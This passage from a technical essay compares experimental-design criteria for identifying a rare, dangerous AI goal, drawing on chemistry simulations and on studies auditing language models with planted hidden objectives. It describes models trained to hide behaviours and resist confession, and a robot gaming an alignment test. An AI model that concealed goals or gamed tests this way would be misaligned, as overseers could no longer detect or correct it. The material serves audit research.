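Guarding against a wrong prior can worsen the neglect of improbable goals. Suppose the developers think that G4's probability could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.01. Test C yields the least information when G4 is least probable, so the worst case uses 0.0001 and lowers C's value to a tenth of what it was. The robust criterion protects the developers from overestimating how much they will learn, but they can still underestimate the probability of a dangerous goal.

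### Low cost on average and in the worst case

The experimenter also has to choose between average and worst case when picking each test in light of earlier results and stopping once the answer is certain. Such a plan forms a *decision tree*, with a test at each branching point. The plan with the lowest expected cost may take a very long time to identify an improbable hypothesis, while the plan with the lowest worst-case cost may have a high average cost. Laber, Cicalese and Saettler (2017) note that the cost a plan doesn't minimize can be exponentially higher than necessary.

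Cicalese, Laber and Saettler (2014), in *Diagnosis determination*, gave an algorithm that builds one tree whose expected cost and worst-case cost are each within a factor proportional to $\log n$ of their own minimum, where $n$ is the number of hypotheses. No efficient algorithm can improve on that growth rate unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The hypotheses can form classes, as in the method of Golovin and colleagues described earlier. The factor in that method's guarantee grows as the smallest prior falls, whereas this one depends only on $n$. A longer version, *Decision Trees for Function Evaluation* (2013), argues that both costs matter because the priors may be inaccurate and because, in medicine, a very slow diagnosis can be fatal.

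A simpler construction lets the experimenter choose the balance between expected and worst-case cost. *Trading off Worst and Expected Cost in Decision Tree Problems* (Saettler, Laber and Cicalese, 2014) combines two trees, one with expected cost $E$ and the other with worst-case cost $W$. The experimenter picks any positive number $\rho$, follows the first tree, and switches to the second just before the total cost would reach $\rho W$.

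The total cost can't exceed $(1+\rho)W$, because the experimenter spends less than $\rho W$ before switching and at most $W$ afterwards. The expected cost is at most $(1+1/\rho)E$, because the experimenter switches only when the first tree would have cost at least $\rho W$, and $(1+\rho)W$ is $1+1/\rho$ times $\rho W$.

For example, suppose the first plan takes 10 tests on average but 500 for one rare goal, while the second never takes more than 40. With $\rho = 1$, the combined plan takes at most 20 tests on average and never more than 80. It therefore identifies even the rare goal within 80 tests, even if that goal's probability is only roughly known. The results assume noise-free tests that can distinguish every pair of hypotheses, and they limit the number of tests rather than the harm from a mistake.

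### All the criteria in the running example

The table gives each criterion's shares in percent. "Prior weights" are the products of the two hypotheses' priors, and a stakes factor multiplies the weight of every pair that includes G4. "Mostly" means more than half the budget, but not nearly all, goes to B. The row for recalculated Box–Hill covers thirty runs with average evidence when G1 is true.

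| Criterion | A | B | C | Stalls on G1–G2? | Neglects G4? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Average separation or efficiency, equal weights | 100 | 0 | 0 | No | Not because of its prior, but C gets nothing |
| Best-separated pair, fixed in advance | 100 | 0 | 0 | No | Not because of its prior, but C gets nothing |
| Average separation, prior weights (Box–Hill fixed in advance) | 100 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
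| Box–Hill, recalculated after each run | 7 | 93 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Average efficiency, prior weights | 0 | 100 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Average separation, prior weights, stakes factor 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 | No | No |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 45 | 17 | 38 | No | No |
| Geometric mean, prior weights | 33 | 67 | 0.3 | Mostly | Yes |
| Geometric mean, prior weights, stakes factor 1,000 | 9 | 14 | 77 | No | No |
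| Harmonic mean, equal weights | 8 | 80 | 11 | Mostly | No |
| Max-min separation, or Chernoff's rule while G1 leads | 0.4 | 98.6 | 1.0 | Yes | Not because of its prior, but C gets very little |
| Max-min efficiency | 33 | 33 | 33 | No | No |
| Max-min separation, G1 and G2 in one class | 31 | 0 | 69 | No | No |
| Max-min separation, all harmless goals in one class | 0 | 0 | 100 | No | No |
| Constrained: best for G1–G4, at least 20% efficiency for G1–G3 | 20 | 0 | 80 | No | No |
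| Evidence requirements, none for G1–G2 (7 tests) | 29 | 0 | 71 | No | No |
| Evidence requirements, 100 to 1 for G1–G2 (238 tests) | 1 | 97 | 2 | Only if the budget is too small | No |
| Resolution-Aware Experimental Design, 5% cap, thirty tests | about 10 | about 73 | about 17 | Mostly | No |

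## What simulations and audits of AI models have found

The comparisons so far use a small example and mostly average results. In practice, results are noisy, and the experimenter also needs a rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough. Chemical engineers have studied both problems by simulation. They pick one model as the truth, generate noisy data from it, and count how often the whole procedure identifies it.

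### Nine models of an enzyme

Donckels, De Pauw and colleagues (2012), in *Performance assessment of the anticipatory approach to optimal experimental design*, compared nine models of glucokinase, an enzyme that carries out the first step in breaking down glucose. The models differ in how the ingredients bind to the enzyme and in whether and how a third substance inhibits it. In each round, the simulated experimenter followed the best-pair rule described earlier and dropped every model that failed a lack-of-fit test. The study varied the measure of a pair's separation but always used the best-pair rule, so it doesn't test averaging or max-min.

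| Measure of separation | True model found | Another model chosen | All models rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Difference in predictions | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Difference relative to measurement noise | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| The same, also allowing for uncertain parameters | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, also counting what the new experiment would teach about the parameters | 89% | 7% | 4% |

Each row covers 150 runs. With the measures in the second and third rows, it took a median of five experiments to identify the model, including the one that started the run. The plain difference took the most experiments, and the last measure, called anticipatory, took the fewest. Fifty randomly chosen experiments weren't enough to identify the model.

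Donckels and colleagues recommend the anticipatory measure because it requires fewer experiments. But 16 of 150 runs using it ended with the wrong model or none, while the slightly slower measure in the third row made no mistakes. Someone checking for a dangerous goal would probably prefer the slower measure. Most of the wrong choices were a model that differs from the true one only in whether the ingredients bind in a fixed order, as one would expect if the closest pair of models determines the error rate.

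The simulations also show that discarding hypotheses along the way is risky. In runs that began from one of the five starting experiments, the first experiment designed with the third measure raised the median number of acceptable models from five to nine. Models that had failed the lack-of-fit test passed it once there was more data. Donckels and colleagues therefore advise retesting every model after each experiment. In the running example, the developers would keep G4 on the list even after a result that seems to exclude it.

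The procedure had no option to stop when the remaining models were too similar to tell apart, so the study can't show how often it would have ended undecided.

### How much depends on the decision rule

Olofsson, Deisenroth and Misener (2018), in *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches*, did allow undecided endings. They simulated four models of a chemical reaction 500 times, with up to 40 experiments after the first five, and compared three criteria that combine pairs differently:

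- The Box–Hill criterion adds up all pairs, weighted by the models' probabilities. The experimenter stops when one model is almost certain.
- The Buzzi-Ferraris criterion, in the version used here, takes the best-separated pair. The experimenter stops when only one model passes a lack-of-fit test.
- A criterion by Michalik and colleagues uses Akaike weights, which score each model by its fit and penalize it for extra parameters. The experimenter stops when one model has nearly all the weight.

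| How experiments were chosen | Decision rule | True model found | True model discarded | Undecided | Average extra experiments |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Box–Hill | Probability | 86% | 14% | 0% | 2.6 |
| Best-separated pair | Lack of fit | 64% | 5% | 31% | 2.9 |
| Akaike weights | Akaike weights | 62% | 38% | 0% | 2.1 |
| At random | Probability | 59% | 41% | 0.4% | 3.4 |
| At random | Lack of fit | 86% | 4% | 10% | 10.4 |

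Each criterion in the first three rows comes with its own decision rule, so those rows don't show that Box–Hill chooses the best experiments. The two random rows show how much the rule affects the results. Under the lack-of-fit rule, choosing experiments at random found the true model more often than designing them did, but it took over three times as many experiments.

In their paper on *GPdoemd*, Olofsson and colleagues separated the two effects. They introduced another criterion, based on the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart all the models' predicted distributions are at once, and tried it with all three decision rules. The task was to identify the correct model of ammonia synthesis from four candidates within 40 additional experiments. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs that identified the correct model and, in brackets, the average number of additional experiments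 in those successful runs.

| Decision rule | Criterion usually paired with it | Jensen–Rényi | Random experiments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability | 81% (20.9) | 87% (22.2) | 2% (34.5) |
| Lack of fit | 81% (20.6) | 84% (21.1) | 10% (14.5) |
| Akaike weights | 100% (7.1) | 100% (6.6) | 73% (21.3) |

Within each row, the differences between the two designed columns could be due to chance. Across rows, the number of experiments needed with the Jensen–Rényi criterion ranged from 7 to 22. The Akaike rule may have had an advantage here, since it favors models with few parameters and the true model was one of the simplest. Nearly all the unsuccessful runs ended without choosing a model, rather than choosing the wrong one.

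In Hoffmann's larger simulation study, every criterion that allowed for uncertain parameters outperformed the plain difference in predictions. His new criteria, two of which avoid the Box–Hill criterion's overestimate of the information in an experiment, were among the most efficient. Their advantage was greatest with many rival models and large measurement errors.

Accounting for uncertainty in predictions can also prevent hasty decisions. In the chemical reaction problem, Olofsson and colleagues repeated the simulations with each model replaced by a statistical approximation that carries its own uncertainty. Box–Hill identified the true model in 96% of runs, up from 86%, but needed 4.3 extra experiments, up from 2.6. With Akaike weights, success rose from 62% to 89%. With the lack-of-fit rule, however, the share of undecided runs rose from 31% to 48%.

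### What one near-duplicate does

A second problem in the same study comes close to testing stalling directly. It has four models of a biochemical network, two of which are nearly identical when the concentration of one substance is low. Olofsson and colleagues ran the simulations with all four models and again without the near-duplicate of the true model. Each run began with 20 observations and allowed up to 100 more.

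| Criterion | True model found, four models | Undecided, four models | True model found, three models | Undecided, three models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Box–Hill | 16% | 76% | 90% | 4% |
| Best-separated pair | 10% | 90% | 77% | 22% |
| Akaike weights | 33% | 59% | 96% | 3% |

Under all three criteria, most runs succeeded with three models but failed with four. The four-model figures overstate the problem, though, because a run counts as undecided even if it has ruled out every model except the two near-duplicates. Such a run would be a success if those two models led to the same decision. Olofsson and colleagues suggest reducing the measurement noise or measuring additional substances, either of which would make a better test.

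How hard it is to identify the true model also depends on which model is true. The *GPdoemd* simulations include five models of how fluids mix. When the third model was true, Box–Hill and Jensen–Rényi identified it in every run under the probability rule, after about four extra experiments. The fifth model closely resembles the fourth. When the fifth was true, Box–Hill identified it in 75% of runs and Jensen–Rényi in 72%, after more than 50 extra experiments.

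The Akaike criterion deserves a closer look because a well-separated pair can't dominate it. If the hypotheses have no adjustable parameters and a plan has $n$ tests, it maximizes

$$\sum_i p_i \,\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-n\Delta_{ij}(w)/2}} .$$

The fraction is the weight hypothesis $i$ would get if the results came out exactly as it predicts. The expected evidence against rival $j$ is $n\Delta_{ij}(w)/2$ nats, so a rival that makes the same predictions as $i$ adds $e^{0} = 1$ to the denominator. A rival with six expected nats against it adds only $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025, so further separation from that rival barely increases the fraction.

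For thirty tests in the running example, the best plan is 2 runs of A, 25 of B and 3 of C. Most of the runs still go to distinguishing G1 from the harmless variant G2, but only after A and C have enough runs to distinguish G1 from G3 and G4. G4's low prior hardly matters because the denominator weights all rivals of G1 equally.

### Counting the models an experiment would eliminate

Alberton, Schwaab and colleagues (2012), in *Design of experiments for discrimination of rival models*, propose a criterion that is easier to interpret, the expected number of eliminated models. They assume that one model is true, use it to predict an experiment's results, refit the other models to those results, and count how many fail an adequacy test. They then repeat this, assuming each of the other models is true in turn. To combine the counts, they consider equal weights, probability weights and max-min.

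In the running example, suppose we replace their adequacy test with a simpler rule, under which a rival is eliminated once the expected evidence against it reaches 4.6 nats, or 100 to 1. Two runs of A and three of C eliminate two rivals if G1 or G2 is true, and all three if G3 or G4 is true. The number eliminated averages 2.5 with equal weights and 2.1 with prior weights, and is 2 in the worst case. No plan with thirty tests can do better on any of these measures, because eliminating G2 when G1 is true, or G1 when G2 is true, would take 230 runs of B.

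The choice between averaging and max-min therefore makes no difference here, although it led to opposite designs for raw separation. Each rival counts at most once, so an easy pair gets no more tests after its rival is ruled out, and a pair that the budget can't separate gets none.

The agreement ends when the developers can run only three tests, enough to test for G3 or G4 but not both. Equal weights and max-min score the two options equally. Prior weights favor testing for G3, by 1.2 to 1.0, so this version can still leave G4, the dangerous goal, untested. Like Fotias's count of surviving hypotheses, the criterion has no term for harm.

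### A driving test for reward functions

These chemical models are all formulas that give a number for every possible experiment. Candidate goals are rarely that precise, but they are when written as reward functions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for a short test that every misaligned reward function in a given class would fail.

They assume that the human and the robot both value situations by a weighted sum of the same known features. The human's weights are $w$, the robot's are $w'$, and the robot counts as aligned if every policy that is optimal for it is also optimal for the human. The construction has three steps:

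1. For each state $s$, compare each action $a$ that is best for the human with each action $b$ that isn't. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the total of each feature, discounted over time, that the human can expect after taking action $a$ and then acting optimally.
2. Write down the condition that the robot must also prefer $a$:

$$w' \cdot \bigl(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\bigr) > 0 .$$

3. Use linear programming to remove every condition that follows from the others. The remaining ones make up the test.

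For example, suppose the only features are collecting a coin and reaching the end of a level, and the human gives them weights of 2 and 1. The robot should prefer the coin alone to the end alone, the end to nothing, and the coin to nothing. The third preference follows from the first two, so asking about the first two is enough. A robot whose only goal is to reach the end fails the first question, and one whose only goal is to collect the coin fails the second.

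The test resembles max-min because every misaligned reward function must fail at least one part of it, however improbable that function is. It needs no priors and will catch any dangerous goal in the class. But this guarantee holds only if the robot is rational and the tester can find out its weights or true preferences. If the tester sees only the robot's actions, the proposed tests are heuristics. A robot that recognizes the test and gives the answers the human wants will pass it.

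Noise would also bring back stalling, because some misaligned weights lie just outside the aligned set. Suppose a robot chooses between two routes by the exponential rule mentioned earlier and scores the wrong route only 0.01 higher than the correct one. It would pick the correct route 49.75% of the time, while a robot with the opposite preference of the same size would pick it 50.25% of the time. Telling them apart at odds of 100 to 1 would take about 92,000 choices, so the developers would first have to decide how much misalignment they can tolerate.

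### Audits of language models with planted behaviors

Nobody can write down the reward function of a large language model in this way, so researchers test auditing methods on models in which they have planted something to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that rate a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams found the objective using the model's training data, internal workings and behavior. The fourth, which had access to neither the model's weights nor its training data, failed. Since the teams had no list of candidate objectives, they had to come up with hypotheses as well as test them.

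Testing auditing methods on a single model reveals little about how they compare, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They made four for each of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They used two ways of planting a behavior and two ways of training the model not to confess it. An AI agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An audit counted as a success if another language model judged any of the guesses correct.

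Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per model with each of 13 sets of tools:

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and the same kind of text completion, with the investigator writing the openings | about 35% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
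| Chat and a tool that pushes the target's internal activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion helped only when another model wrote the openings, which suggests that deciding what to ask is a large part of the difficulty. But tool output didn't count toward the investigator's budget, and the best tool returned a whole batch of answers at once. The investigator may therefore have done better because it had more tests rather than better ones.

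Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools reveal the behavior under investigation without improving the audit. The investigator may use the tool too little, fail to separate signal from noise, or fail to form a hypothesis from the evidence. A design criterion can help choose tests, but the investigator must already have a list of hypotheses.

Success also depended on how the behavior was planted. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the target had learned its behavior from documents describing it. It helped much less when the target had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. A goal that a model develops on its own during ordinary training isn't learned from such documents and may be harder to find than any of these planted behaviors, so these success rates are a poor guide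 to how often an audit would find one.

Every target in the benchmark has a planted behavior, and the investigator knows there is one to find. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. This design is like leaving G1 off the list of hypotheses in the running example.

### Averages and worst cases in an audit

*AuditBench* compares auditing tools rather than rules for choosing the next test. The investigator picks its own questions without being given probabilities or stakes for the possible behaviors. Still, the benchmark's overall success rate is an average with equal weights, so missing a secret loyalty lowers a tool's score as much as missing flattery.

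The published counts show that judging a tool by its average case or its worst case can lead to different conclusions. They cover two behaviors, concern for animal welfare and a tendency to defer to users, with 64 audits of each.

| Hidden behavior | Found with chat only | Found with chat and Petri transcripts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Animal welfare | 60 (94%) | 37 (58%) |
| Deferring to users | 17 (27%) | 41 (64%) |

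Averaged over these two behaviors, the tools are about equal, at 60% and 61%. Petri does much better in the worst case, at 58% against 27%. The max-min criterion would use Petri in about nine audits out of ten and chat alone in the rest, which would find each behavior about 61% of the time. Over all 14 behaviors, chat alone has the higher average. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two for their strong contrast, so the calculation illustrates how the criteria can differ but can't show which is better for audits in general.

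Petri also comes closest of the tools to giving improbable, harmful goals their own tests. It generates transcripts from 106 prepared scenarios, many of which give the target an opportunity for serious sabotage, and the investigator sees the 50 transcripts that Petri rated most concerning and bizarre. Sheshadri and colleagues think this narrow focus limited Petri's success, because most of the planted behaviors were unrelated to sabotage. A low average on such a benchmark is therefore not a good reason to drop tests for sabotage.

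An auditor that chose its tests by expected information could also miss the most useful ones if they need preparation. Hassoon and Dredze (2026), in *Capability-Gated Planning*, study automated planners that score each action by the information it will yield within a fixed number of steps. Building an instrument yields no information by itself, so if the useful measurement would come after those steps, the planner scores building the instrument below any available measurement that yields even a little information.

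Suppose a planner looks one step ahead and wants to be 99% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question. A simple test costs 1 and is right 55% of the time. It yields 0.02 nats, as much as one run of test B, so the planner needs about 225 of these tests on average. After two preparatory steps costing 10 each, it could run a test that gives the answer for certain, at a total cost of 21, but it never takes the first step. Looking further ahead solves this case but fails when more preparatory steps are needed. Hassoon and Dredze prove that for any fixed horizon, the planner's cost can be arbitrarily many times the lowest possible cost.

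They constructed these cases to make the planner fail, and they don't claim that long chains of preparation are common in real research. But even a short chain could matter for an auditor of AI agents. The simulated bank account suggested earlier takes work to build and provides no information until the agent can access it. Hassoon and Dredze's own planner avoids the problem by estimating the total remaining cost of reaching an answer, including building whatever the decisive test requires.
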